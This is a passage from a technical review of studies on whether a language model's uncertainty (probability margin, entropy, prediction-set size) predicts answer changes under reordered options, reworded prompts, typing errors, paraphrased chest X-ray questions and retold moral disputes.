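Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested the uncertainty half of the conjecture with the models' own probabilities. They ran 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options. They asked each question once for every rotation of its options (ABCD, DABC and so on), so each option appeared once in each position. They counted a flip when the model chose a different option, regardless of its letter. A model that always answers A therefore flips, because A labels a different option each time.

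For benchmarks with at least three options, the difference in probability between the top two options in the original order separated questions whose answers flipped from those whose answers did not, with a median AUROC of 0.85. This margin is measured from one prompt, so this is the kind of test that the toxicity experiment lacked, and the link is fairly strong. The margin also identified flipping questions among those the model got wrong in every order, so a small margin doesn't just indicate that a question is hard enough for the model to miss sometimes.

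Flip rates also fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95 across model-benchmark pairs. This is partly arithmetic, because a question whose answer flips must be answered wrongly at least once. A model that is 95% accurate on four-option questions can flip on at most 20% of them. But Ok and colleagues found the same association where this limit had no effect.

Their results also support the position half of the conjecture. The changed answers leaned towards the letters the model favoured in general. PriDe, a method by Zheng and colleagues, estimates how much a model favours each letter regardless of which option it labels, and divides that preference out. On benchmarks with at least three options, it reduced the unevenness of the changed answers across letters by roughly a third but left the flip rate almost unchanged.

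If the bonus $b$ were the same for every question, removing it would eliminate the flips. Its size probably varies between questions, as Pezeshkpour and Hruschka supposed, although Ok and colleagues could not rule out errors in estimating the preference. This variation would also explain why the margin predicts flips so well. Misrankings like the one between the 87% and 52% answers arise when the bonus is strong and uniform, and are less regular when it differs between questions.

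Multiplying each option's probabilities under an order and its reverse, then picking the option with the largest product, removed about a third of the flips. But accuracy rose by only 2.8 points, while the share of questions on which the model chose the same wrong option in every order rose by 6.2 points.

Two findings reported in *Bits or permutations?* (2026) limit how far these results apply to everyday use. Tamba tried every answer order on four models available through commercial interfaces and could detect position bias only where base accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Above that range, there may be too few questions with nearly tied options for position to affect the answer. Earlier work found that when a model's written answer differs from its most probable first token, the written answer is less sensitive to option order. Ok and colleagues based their main results on the most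 probable answer letter, so a user who reads full replies may see fewer flips.

### Rewritten instructions

In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) left the options in place and rewrote the instructions. For each dataset they wrote 12 prompt templates by hand, three in each of four styles: a plain question, a polite request, a role for the model ("You are a very helpful AI assistant") and an explicit output format. They then measured how often switching templates changed whether the model answered correctly.

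Let $Y(p)$ be 1 if the model answers a question correctly under prompt $p$ and 0 if it does not. The sensitivity of the question is the average difference over all pairs of prompts:

$$S = \frac{1}{\binom{12}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left| Y(p_i) - Y(p_j) \right| .$$

Twelve prompts make 66 pairs. If the model is right under 11 prompts and wrong under one, the wrong answer differs from each of the right ones, so 11 pairs disagree and $S$ is 11/66, or 0.17. With nine right and three wrong, 27 pairs disagree and $S$ is 0.41. An even split gives the maximum, 36/66, or 0.55. The PromptSensiScore is the average of $S$ over a dataset, and Zhuo and colleagues generally consider a model robust if its score is below 0.1.

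To find out why some questions are more sensitive than others, they ran Mistral-7B-Instruct, InternLM2-7B-Chat and InternLM2-20B-Chat on CommonsenseQA. They defined a model's confidence on a question as the probability of its most probable token, averaged over the 12 prompts. They then grouped the questions by sensitivity and found that, in all three models, average confidence fell as sensitivity rose. They conclude that prompt sensitivity is an outward sign of low confidence.

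This result is in the direction expected from the boundary argument, but the test is partly circular because it measures both confidence and flips on the same 12 prompts. Average confidence can fall solely because of the prompts that flipped the answer, even when confidence was high on the first prompt.

The bar chart shows that these three models don't usually answer a sensitive question with a confident A under some prompts and an equally confident B under others. If they did, their average confidence would be as high on sensitive questions as on stable ones. The chart doesn't show how much a user could learn from a single prompt.

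The sensitivity score also misses some flips, because it records only changes in correctness. Suppose a model is wrong under all 12 prompts but picks each of the four wrong options three times. Its chosen option differs in 54 of the 66 pairs, yet $S$ is 0 and the question counts as perfectly robust. Models are probably unsure about many such questions, which would lower the average confidence of the "robust" group and make the link between confidence and robustness look weaker than it is.

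The same feature means that failing consistently also lowers a model's sensitivity score. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-4o was right 80% of the time and had a PromptSensiScore of 0.15, while Llama3-70B was right 71% of the time and scored 0.07. Zhuo and colleagues found that Llama3-70B tended to fail hard problems under every prompt, whereas GPT-4o solved some of them under certain prompts. They describe the choice as one between a more capable but less stable model and a less capable but more stable one.

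The strength of the link is also unclear, because Zhuo and colleagues report group averages without a correlation or an AUROC. Averages can fall steadily even if individual questions vary widely. For example, if a fifth of the questions were sensitive and their confidence were 0.1 lower on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15 within each group, the correlation between sensitivity and confidence would be only −0.26.

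Some of the measured sensitivity may come from how models format their replies. Only three of the 12 CommonsenseQA templates explicitly ask for a letter. On a science question from another dataset, InternLM2-7B-Chat started its reply with "A physical model would be least helpful". The first token could be mistaken for option A, although the model meant D. Zhuo and colleagues don't explain how they located the answer token in replies like this. They found that showing the model one solved example reduced sensitivity more than adding further examples did. On the science dataset, solved examples reduced sensitivity without improving accuracy much, which would make sense if the model mainly learned from them how to format its answer.

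### Typing errors in French

In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) avoided the circularity by measuring the margin before editing the questions. They took questions from seven French datasets and introduced one of three kinds of error: missing apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai"), missing accents ("ecole" for "école") or letters swapped for neighbours on a French keyboard. Each question had a light version, with about 5% of its words changed, and a heavy version, with about 10% changed. For missing apostrophes, the shares were about 2.5% and 5%. The heavy version kept all the light edits and added more. Two language models and a team of human reviewers checked that the edits left the correct answers unchanged.

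They tested three Qwen3 models and three Gemma 3 models on 3,360 questions. They scored each answer code, such as "A)", as a continuation of the prompt and applied the softmax to the scores to get probabilities, so there was no random sampling. For each model, they then split the questions it had answered correctly in the original version into quartiles by the difference in probability between the top two options.

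Yu and colleagues plot the flip rate of each quartile without printing the values. The counts they report are enough to work out the rate for the lowest quartile and the combined rate for the other three. These are the shares of initially correct answers that became wrong:

| Model | Lowest margins, light edits | Other three quartiles, light edits | Lowest margins, heavy edits | Other three quartiles, heavy edits |
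|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 0.3% | 15.9% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.7% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.1% | 0.2% | 10.9% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16.4% | 2.0% | 21.6% | 4.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.7% | 0.1% | 15.5% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 9.5% | 0.2% | 11.8% | 0.6% |

Under heavy edits, the lowest quartile contained between 83% and 94% of the right-to-wrong flips in five of the six models. In Gemma-3-4B it contained 63%, and the second quartile also had a noticeable number. Gemma-3-4B was the least accurate model, at 62% on the unedited questions. Uncertainty accounts for fewer of its flips, as with the oldest and weakest models in the studies of human disagreement, but one more model is weak evidence for a general rule.

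If a user flagged every answer in the lowest quartile by margin, the flag would have an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.85 under heavy edits. Ranking answers by margin would probably do somewhat better, because the flag treats all answers within a quartile alike. These results are close to the median of 0.85 that Ok and colleagues found for reordered options, even though typing errors and reordering are very different changes. But most flagged answers would be false alarms, since between 78% and 89% of the lowest quartile stayed correct even under heavy edits.

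Pooling the seven datasets may make the link look stronger than it is within any one of them. A dataset with small margins and many flips, such as one that asks for the star rating of a product review, would fill the lowest-margin quartile and raise that quartile's flip rate even if margins didn't predict flips among the reviews. Ok and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the AUROC separately for each benchmark.

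The edits also affected some questions much more than others. For Qwen3-8B, the heavy edits reduced the right answer's lead over the best wrong option by an average of 0.11 in log score, but by an average of 1.14 among answers that flipped from right to wrong. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 0.22 and 3.81. Flipped answers were bound to show larger reductions than average, because an answer flips only if the reduction is large enough to erase its lead. Still, the lead before the edit can't identify which questions a typing error will affect a lot.

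### The flips that start from a wrong answer

The quartiles include only questions that the model first answered correctly. This leaves out answers that changed from wrong to right and from one wrong option to another. Yu and colleagues report the total number of flips, so one can work out how many are missing. These are the figures for heavy edits:

| Model | Answers that flipped | Share of flips from a wrong answer | Flip rate of right answers | Flip rate of wrong answers |
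|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.9% | 42% | 4.6% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.9% | 45% | 3.4% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 48% | 2.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 11.5% | 54% | 8.5% | 16.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 6.7% | 48% | 4.6% | 13.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5.4% | 50% | 3.4% | 12.6% |

About half of all flips started from a wrong answer, and wrong answers flipped two to four times as often as right ones. Including only answers that were originally right therefore makes the models look more stable than they are. A user running a model on new questions also can't apply the quartiles as Yu and colleagues defined them, because the user doesn't know which answers are right.

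It is unclear whether the margin also predicts the missing flips. Wrong answers tend to have smaller margins, which would help explain why they flip more. But the Gemma models were often confidently wrong. Gemma-3-27B gave its chosen option a probability of at least 80% in 559 of its 717 wrong answers. Ninety of the 717 flipped under heavy edits, so either some of the confident ones flipped or more than half of the 158 less confident ones did. Ok and colleagues found that when the options were reordered, the margin still predicted flips among questions that the model always got wrong, which is some reason to expect the same for typing errors.

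### Margin, top probability and entropy

These results concern margins and top probabilities, and Shannon entropy would not always rank the same questions in the same order. Two of the seven French datasets have two options per question. On these, all three measures give identical rankings. On the other five, which have three to five options, the rankings can differ because entropy also depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability. Here are three possible answers to the question of how many stars a review deserves:

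| Probabilities, from most to least likely | Top probability | Margin in probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48, 0.47, 0.05, 0, 0 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 1.24 bits |
| 0.40, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 2.17 bits |
| 0.68, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 1.54 bits |

The near-tie (0.48 against 0.47) is the least certain answer by margin, the second least certain by top probability and the most certain by entropy. Yet a typing error or a new option order is most likely to flip this answer. Such near-ties are probably common in star ratings, where a model may put nearly all its probability on four and five stars and split it almost evenly between them. In Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's experiments, too, the uncertainty was mostly between two options. Measuring uncertainty by entropy instead of margin in these experiments could therefore show a weaker link with flips, even though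 the models and their flips were the same.

Pooling datasets with different numbers of options would require normalised entropy, but normalising leaves the order of the three star ratings unchanged.

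## Clinical answers: chest X-ray questions and record extraction

Entropy and margin can differ on which answer is least certain when a model chooses among five star ratings, but not when it chooses between yes and no, so a study of yes/no questions tests both measures at once. Sadanandan and Behzadan's study of yes/no questions about chest X-rays provides the most direct evidence that output entropy under one wording predicts flips under others. A second team looked for the same link in answers drawn from patient records and found a weaker one.

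### Entropy and reworded X-ray questions

The main model is MedGemma 4B, which takes an image and a question such as "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lungs). Sadanandan and Behzadan run it once, without generating a full reply, and compute the entropy from the logits of "Yes" and "No" for the first token. This procedure is deterministic, so the noise floor should be close to zero.

The questions come from two collections. MIMIC-CXR, from a hospital in Boston, supplied 196 questions. The researchers had fine-tuned the model on other questions from this collection, and the two sets of questions share some images. PadChest, from Spain, supplied 861 questions and was not used in the fine-tuning. Each PadChest question has about five paraphrases, which a language model wrote for the PSF-Med benchmark. A question counts as flipping if any paraphrase changes the answer.

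On PadChest, 114 of the 861 answers flipped (13.2%), and entropy predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.823 (95% interval 0.778 to 0.864). On average, the answers that flipped had 0.17 nats (0.25 bits) more entropy than the stable ones. On MIMIC-CXR, the AUROC was 0.821.

Sadanandan and Behzadan repeated the fine-tuning with five random seeds and got 0.828 ± 0.021, even though the five models' accuracy on PadChest ranged from 52% to 92%. LLaVA-RAD, a 7-billion-parameter radiology model with a different design, reached 0.83 on PadChest and 0.905 on MIMIC-CXR after similar fine-tuning. All three values are close to the median of 0.85 for reordered multiple-choice options.

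Some of the paraphrases change what the question asks. If the answer to "Is X present?" is yes, the answer to "Can you rule out X?" should be no, and a model that switches has made no mistake. The researchers therefore recomputed the AUROC without such rewrites, and then also without those that reverse the question by negation:

| Paraphrases kept | Number | Items that flip | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
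| All | 4,251 | 114 | 0.823 |
| Same kind of question | 3,501 | 107 | 0.827 |
| Same kind of question, no negation | 3,394 | 104 | 0.826 |

They conclude that users do not need to filter paraphrases by meaning before relying on entropy. But the strictest definition reclassifies only ten items, so the AUROC could not change much. The filter could matter more for a model that responds to "rule out" as it should. It also depends on rule-based labels, and clinicians had individually reviewed a rewrite for only 28 of the 861 items.

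### A model that nearly always answers yes

LLaVA-RAD without the fine-tuning has the highest AUROC on PadChest, 0.95. But it answered yes to 89.6% of the questions, so its AUROC is misleading in the way Sadanandan and Behzadan warn about. Suppose that nearly all its margins lie between 1 and 5 on the yes side, and that a paraphrase rarely moves a margin by more than 1. Then only the few answers with margins near 1 can flip, and these have the highest entropy, so entropy ranks them almost perfectly.

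Accuracy does not expose the problem either, because yes is the correct answer to 81% of these questions. In the first version of the paper, the untuned LLaVA-RAD answered yes 99.3% of the time and was 83% accurate. Its AUROC of 0.928 rested on only 11 flipped answers. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore treat the fine-tuned LLaVA-RAD as the proper check on their MedGemma result. SAIL Lab, their group at the University of New Haven, also marks any result on its public flip-rate leaderboard where a model said yes to more than 98% of the original questions, and leaves it out of the model's average.

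### What an entropy threshold catches

A hospital could use entropy as a screen by accepting the model's low-entropy answers and sending the rest to a radiologist. If it accepts the 80% of answers with the lowest entropy (80% coverage), the error rate among accepted answers falls from 8.6% to 3.3%, and the share of items that flip falls from 12.1% to 5.7%. The 12.1% figure matches the strictest definition of a flip, which 104 items meet.

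These percentages translate into counts as follows:

| | Accepted (689 items) | Sent to a radiologist (172 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Items that flip | 39 | 65 |
| Items that do not flip | 650 | 107 |
| Wrong answers | 23 | 51 |

The screen misses 39 of the 104 flipping items, or about 38%, and 31% of the errors. Of the answers it sends to a radiologist, 38% would have flipped, compared with 12% of all answers, so there are far fewer false alarms than in the French typing experiment.

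A stricter threshold catches more flips. Sadanandan and Behzadan chose one using a random half of the PadChest items and applied it to the other half. Of the accepted answers, 1.6% flipped and 0.6% were wrong, but the model answered only 21% of the questions. They regard this as the limit of the trade-off, not a practical setting.

Measures of uncertainty that took more computation did no better. Ten passes with small random changes to the added weights gave almost the same entropy as one pass. In the first version of the paper, the researchers also averaged the probabilities of five fine-tuned models. The entropy of the average had an AUROC of 0.377, meaning that flipping items tended to have lower entropy than stable ones. However, the flips came from one model, and entropy from a group of models need not describe any one model's decision boundary. Four of the five models also answered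 fewer than half of the PadChest questions correctly.

### The same test without consistency training

The MedGemma that produced the 0.823 is not the model Google released. Sadanandan and Behzadan had trained it to give the same answer to paraphrases, using LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones (here about 0.1% of the total). They describe the training in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026). For a question and a paraphrase with yes/no probabilities $p$ and $p'$ and correct answer $y$, the training minimises

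$$\tfrac12\left[D(p \,\|\, p') + D(p' \,\|\, p)\right] - \lambda\left[\log p(y) + \log p'(y)\right],$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference that is zero when two distributions are identical, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second part. The first part penalises different answers to the two wordings and the second penalises wrong answers. When the researchers used the first part alone, the model learned to answer yes to everything.

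The training cut the share of PadChest items that flip from 74% to 13%. Whether entropy also predicted flips before the training matters to anyone using an ordinary model, but the current version of the entropy study gives no AUROC for the untuned MedGemma. The first version does:

| Model | Questions | Items that flip, first version | AUROC, first version | AUROC, current version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
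| MedGemma, fine-tuned | PadChest | 43.5% | 0.711 | 0.823 |
| MedGemma, fine-tuned | MIMIC-CXR | 20.4% | 0.807 | 0.821 |
| MedGemma, untuned | PadChest | 81.7% | 0.593 | not given |
| MedGemma, untuned | MIMIC-CXR | 42.9% | 0.518 | not given |
| LLaVA-RAD, fine-tuned | PadChest | 25.4% | 0.706 | 0.83 |
| LLaVA-RAD, fine-tuned | MIMIC-CXR | 21.8% | 0.878 | 0.905 |
| LLaVA-RAD, untuned | PadChest | 1.5% | 0.928 | 0.95 |
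| LLaVA-RAD, untuned | MIMIC-CXR | 30.8% | 0.881 | not given |

For the untuned MedGemma, entropy was barely better than guessing on MIMIC-CXR (0.518) and only a little better on PadChest. The MIMIC-CXR set had just 98 questions in that version, so the 0.518 could be off by about 0.12 either way, but even the top of that range is far below 0.807. The untuned LLaVA-RAD reached 0.881 on MIMIC-CXR, where almost a third of its answers flipped. So entropy can predict flips without consistency training, but the untuned version of the model behind the main result shows little sign of this.

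On MIMIC-CXR, entropy barely separates the untuned MedGemma's flipping answers from its stable ones (the AUROC is near 0.5) because the model is confident in both. The flipping answers had an average entropy of 0.22 bits and the stable ones 0.08, both low compared with the 0.47 bits of a 90/10 split between two answers. A few very uncertain answers could explain the almost threefold difference, by raising the flipping group's average while most of that group is as confident as the stable one.

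In an extreme case from the LoRA paper, the untuned model answered "Is there pleural effusion?" with a log-odds margin of 8.75 for yes, a probability of 99.98%. Asked "Is pleural fluid present?" about the same image, it gave a margin of −0.625, so the probability of yes fell to 35% and the answer flipped. The entropy of the first answer is about 0.002 bits, so no useful entropy threshold would have flagged it.

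Consistency training makes such jumps rarer. On 158 MIMIC-CXR questions, it reduced the average change in margin between two wordings from 1.63 to 0.33. If the changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, their standard deviation drops from about 2.0 to 0.4. A 90/10 answer then goes from flipping in 14% of rewordings to almost never flipping, while a 60/40 answer still flips in about 16%. The training therefore removes the flips that entropy cannot predict, but many of the predictable ones remain. This calculation assumes that training leaves the margins unchanged, which isn't quite true, because the fine-tuned model's answers were also less confident. But the flip rate fell by half or more, whereas it would have stayed the same if the margins had shrunk in proportion to the changes.

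The 74% also calls for caution. Sadanandan and Behzadan call the 861 items a "flip bank", which suggests they chose items prone to flipping. On SAIL Lab's leaderboard, which covers all 8,445 yes/no questions from PadChest, MedGemma 4B changes its answer in 13.4% of question-paraphrase pairs. At that rate, five independent paraphrases would flip about half of all items at least once, and fewer if flips cluster on certain items. If the bank consists largely of items that the untuned model flipped on, almost any change to the model would reduce the flip rate. On a separate set of 250 PadChest questions, the same kind of training reduced the flip rate only from 13.6% to 7.8%.

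The two versions of the entropy study also report different results, for reasons that aren't fully clear from the papers. The fine-tuned MedGemma's accuracy on PadChest was 72% in the first version and 91% in the current one. The current version describes rescaling the 16-bit PadChest images before reducing them to the 8 bits that the model expects, and different image handling in the first version could explain the increase. In the first version, raising the confidence threshold soon stopped reducing flips, and 26% of answers flipped even among the most confident tenth. In the current version, almost none flip at a similar level of caution, so damaged images may have caused many of those confident flips. But image conversion on PadChest could not explain the 0.518 on MIMIC-CXR.

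Newer and larger models still flip on these questions. In August 2026, SAIL Lab tested several on the 500 hardest questions from each of three collections. GPT-5.6 Sol changed its answer in 9.7% of pairs, Claude Opus 5 in 8.4% with thinking mode off and 9.5% with it on, and Kimi K3 in 5.7%. The leaderboard records answers but not their probabilities, so it can't be used to test whether entropy predicts these flips.

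### Stable answers that do not depend on the image

An answer can stay the same across paraphrases because the model is ignoring the image. *Consistent but Dangerous* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) repeated the PadChest questions without the X-ray. Of the fine-tuned MedGemma's 861 answers, 463 (54%) stayed the same across all paraphrases and also when the image was missing. Across the models tested, such answers tended to have lower entropy than answers that depended on the image but flipped between paraphrases. A screen that accepts low-entropy answers will therefore let through most of the stable answers that don't depend on the image.

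An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the image, since the X-ray may have changed the probability without moving it past 50%. With the untuned LLaVA-RAD, for example, removing the image usually shifted the probabilities but rarely changed the answers. The answer will also stay the same if the model already leans towards yes without the image and the X-ray supports yes.

The accuracies in the paper nevertheless imply that the fine-tuned MedGemma answered about 98% of the questions correctly without the X-ray, which suggests something odd about the questions. Without the image, it gave the same answer as with the image to 618 of the 861 questions, and about 610 of those answers were right. It gave the opposite answer to the other 243. Only about 7 of those had been right with the image, so about 236 must have been right without it, for a total of about 846. The same calculation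 gives 98% for the untuned MedGemma.

Always answering yes would score only 81%, so the model must also be able to infer most of the "no" answers from the wording. One question in the paper whose answer is no is whether there is "any acute abnormality", which might be paired mostly with normal X-rays. Even the 91% accuracy in the current version of the entropy study is lower than the model's apparent accuracy from the text alone.

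The PadChest result may therefore reflect a conflict between image and text. If the wording strongly suggests yes and the X-ray seems to suggest no, the margin will be small and a paraphrase can flip the answer. Entropy would still predict those flips, but it might do less well on questions that can be answered only from the image. MIMIC-CXR is probably a fairer test, because about half the correct answers in the earlier set of 98 questions were yes. The AUROC on MIMIC-CXR is almost the same as on PadChest, though it comes from far fewer questions.

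### Prediction sets and patient records

Clinical abstraction means reading a patient's notes and recording a fact from them, such as the type of a disease. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, Kolbeinsson, Timbie and colleagues (2026) studied how rewording a model's instructions affects this work. They used three tasks: deciding whether a patient's chart supports a clinician's request, deciding whether a model's reply to such a request is correct, and choosing which of six labels describes a patient's multiple sclerosis. They had a language model write three variants of each prompt and, for each example, measured the share of variants that changed the answer.

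One measure of uncertainty was the size of a conformal prediction set, which contains every label that remains plausible. The cut-off for plausibility is set so that the correct label is included at a chosen rate, here 90%. To find the cut-off, one takes examples with known answers and scores each as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. With 50 such examples, the standard recipe uses the 46th smallest score. For a new example, the set contains every label for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the cut-off. The 90% rate is an average over examples and does not hold for each one separately.

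The first version of the X-ray study built the same kind of sets. The threshold for 90% was 0.693, so a set included any answer with a probability of at least 0.307. If the model split 80/20 between yes and no, the set held only the more probable answer, while a 60/40 split put both in the set. About 42% of the questions had both yes and no in their set.

For a yes/no task, set size measures uncertainty more coarsely than entropy does. A 60/40 answer and a 51/49 answer can both get two labels, although the second should flip more easily. Set size can even shrink as uncertainty rises. If the model gives the correct label a high probability on more than 90% of the examples, the threshold can fall below 0.5. At a threshold of 0.4, a label needs a probability of at least 0.6 to enter the set, so a 55/45 answer gets an empty set, and the least certain answers have the smallest sets. With six labels,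 set size can distinguish more levels of uncertainty.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues planned to compare set sizes between stable and unstable examples and to compute the rank correlation between set size and flip rate, but they report neither result for any task or model. They do report a correlation of 0.204 (p = 0.056) between stability and the margin in probability, apparently for the yes/no task about charts with MedGemma 4B. Examples that never flipped had margins close to 1, and the typical margin fell as the flip rate rose, but with a wide spread. They conclude that certainty alone is not a reliable guide to stability.

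To compare this with the X-ray study one needs both results on the same scale. When an outcome has only two values, such as flips and does not flip, the rank correlation $\rho$ follows from the AUROC $A$ and the share $f$ of items that flip (ignoring tied entropies):

$$\rho = \sqrt{12}\,\left(A - \tfrac12\right)\sqrt{f(1-f)} .$$

For the fine-tuned MedGemma on PadChest, an AUROC of 0.823 with 13.2% of items flipping gives 0.38. In the study's first version, an AUROC of 0.711 with 43.5% flipping gives 0.36, so the two versions nearly agree by this measure. For the untuned MedGemma, the measure is 0.12 on PadChest and 0.03 on MIMIC-CXR.

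The correlation of 0.204 from patient records lies between the results for the untuned and the fine-tuned X-ray model. The comparison is rough because Kolbeinsson and colleagues graded flips in four steps. Their estimate is also imprecise, because the p-value implies about 88 examples. The 95% interval is roughly 0 to 0.40, which includes both no link and the link in the fine-tuned X-ray model. The clustering of margins near 1 may also lower the correlation, because differences between 0.998 and 0.999 affect the ranking but hardly affect the chance of a flip. The records study therefore does not contradict the X-ray study, and it fits the pattern in which MedGemma shows only a weak link until someone trains it for consistency.

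For the rest of their experiments, Kolbeinsson and colleagues used models on Amazon's Bedrock service, which returned labels without probabilities. They could not measure entropy for these models, so they tried to reduce flips directly. They had a language model propose new prompts and picked the one with the best combined score for accuracy and stability. This lowered the flip rate in eight of nine combinations of model and task, compared with choosing prompts for accuracy alone.

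The largest drop in flip rate may be another case of a model settling on one answer. On the yes/no task about charts, Llama 4 Maverick's flip rate fell from 31% to 4%, but its accuracy also fell, from 63% to 53%. The reported average and spread over three runs are consistent with scores of 26, 26 and 27 out of 50. A prompt that made the model answer yes to nearly every question would explain both the low flip rate and the near-identical scores, but confirming this would require the shares of yes and no answers. Claude Haiku 4.5's improvement on judging replies is more convincing, because its flip rate fell from 9% to 2% while its accuracy dropped by less than three points.

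## Moral verdicts on retold disputes

Repeat-sampling entropy needs only a model's answers, so it also works with services that return labels without probabilities. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests it on moral questions, using 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged every post, choosing from five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the post gives too little information. These disputes have no answer key, so a flip shows that a model is inconsistent but not which verdict was wrong.

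A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote 11 altered versions of each post:

| Family | Versions | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Surface edits | 3 | One sentence disappears, one trivial detail changes, or one irrelevant sentence appears |
| Viewpoint | 2 | The story moves to the third person, or stays in the first person without the Reddit language |
| Persuasion | 6 | The narrator adds a remark, such as that friends took his side or that he has done this before |

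The four models judged the altered versions 129,156 times and the originals 35,268 times. A verdict counts as a flip if it differs from the model's most common verdict in three runs on the original post.

In one post, the narrator's girlfriend, who often suffers severe anxiety after drinking caffeine, asked him to make her a cup of Earl Grey tea. He asked whether she was sure and nudged her to change her mind, and she felt judged. The original post ends with him asking whether he was wrong to question her. Three models answered that no one was at fault, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend. In one altered version, the events are the same, but the narrator ends by saying that he doesn't think he did anything wrong. The three models that had blamed no one now blamed him.

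### Entropy from repeated verdicts

To measure uncertainty, van Nuenen and Sachdeva drew 200 of the disputes at random and asked each model for 15 verdicts on each, at a temperature of 0.4. They applied Shannon's formula to the shares of the five verdicts and divided by the logarithm of 5. If 12 of the 15 verdicts agree and the other three are all of one other kind, the normalised entropy is

$$\frac{-(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2)}{\ln 5} = \frac{0.500}{1.609} \approx 0.31 .$$

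For the test itself, they used the verdict from run 1 as the baseline for counting flips and computed the entropy only from runs 2 to 15. Suppose run 1 produced an unusual verdict and the other 14 runs all agreed. Most altered versions would then get the usual verdict, and each of those would count as a flip. If the entropy also included run 1, this dispute would score 0.15 instead of 0, and entropy would seem to have predicted flips that a single odd draw had caused.

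### How well entropy predicted the flips

The correlation between entropy and flip rate was positive for every model, from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, so entropy accounts for between 5% and 24% of the variance in flip rates. In the curves Van Nuenen and Sachdeva fitted for each model, the flip probability is 0.15 to 0.25 at an entropy of 0.05 and 0.35 to 0.55 at an entropy of 0.4, so verdicts on the uncertain disputes flip about twice as often.

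The paper's abstract reports a stronger link, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.71 between "self-consistency" and flip rates, or 14% to 50% of the variance. The body of the paper never derives these figures. They may come from a different measure, such as agreement across three runs, or from using the same runs for the predictor and the baseline, which would inflate the correlation. The lower figures are the ones to use because the paper describes the procedure behind them.

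Entropy from a few runs is a coarse measure for a model that rarely changes its verdict. With 15 runs, the smallest value above zero is 0.15, for a 14–1 split. GPT-4.1's average was 0.043, so at least 70% of the disputes must have had zero entropy. Entropy can't rank those disputes, which probably helps explain why GPT-4.1 has the weakest correlation. DeepSeek's average was higher, at 0.157, which left more room for entropy to distinguish between disputes.

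The low temperature makes the problem worse. A one-token choice that is 80/20 at a temperature of 1 becomes 97/3 at 0.4, and 14 runs then all agree about 65% of the time. So a moderately uncertain verdict will often look certain, even though retelling the dispute could easily change it.

The correlations may also overstate how well entropy predicts flips caused by wording. Each flip is a difference between two sampled verdicts, so some would occur even if the text were unchanged. These chance flips occur mostly in high-entropy disputes, because repeat-sampling entropy measures disagreement among verdicts on the same text. Splitting the runs prevents one odd draw from affecting both the entropy and flip measurements, but it doesn't remove the chance flips.

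Some verdicts would flip even if the prompt stayed the same. An entropy of about 0.4 corresponds to a 9–5 or an 11–2–1 split over 14 runs, and two runs of the identical prompt would disagree 46% of the time with the first split and 36% with the second. The fitted curves give a flip probability of 35% to 55% for such disputes, so altering the prompt produced about as many flips as repeating it would have. At an entropy of 0.05, identical runs would disagree only about 4% of the time, but 15% to 25% of the verdicts flipped. Most flips on these low-entropy disputes therefore came from the alterations, and entropy did not predict them.

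Retelling may still affect verdicts on uncertain disputes. When a model is about equally likely to give either of two verdicts, the flip rate will be near 50% whether or not the retelling shifts the probabilities. To separate the effect of retelling from chance, each altered version would have to be run several times too, and its most common verdict compared with the original's.

### Why temperature 0 does not remove the variation

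Random sampling explains why a model at a temperature of 0.4 gives different verdicts on the same post. At temperature 0, identical prompts should get identical answers, but on most commercial services they don't.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software chooses the order of addition to suit the batch's size. That size depends on how many other people are using the service, so the same prompt can get slightly different logits at different times.

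Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B for a 1,000-token reply about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers fixed the order in which the model's computations add numbers, all 1,000 replies were the same.

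This suggests that the form of a classifier's answer matters, because a model that reasons before choosing a label has more places to diverge than one that returns only the label. A change at any of several hundred tokens can lead it through a different argument to a different verdict.

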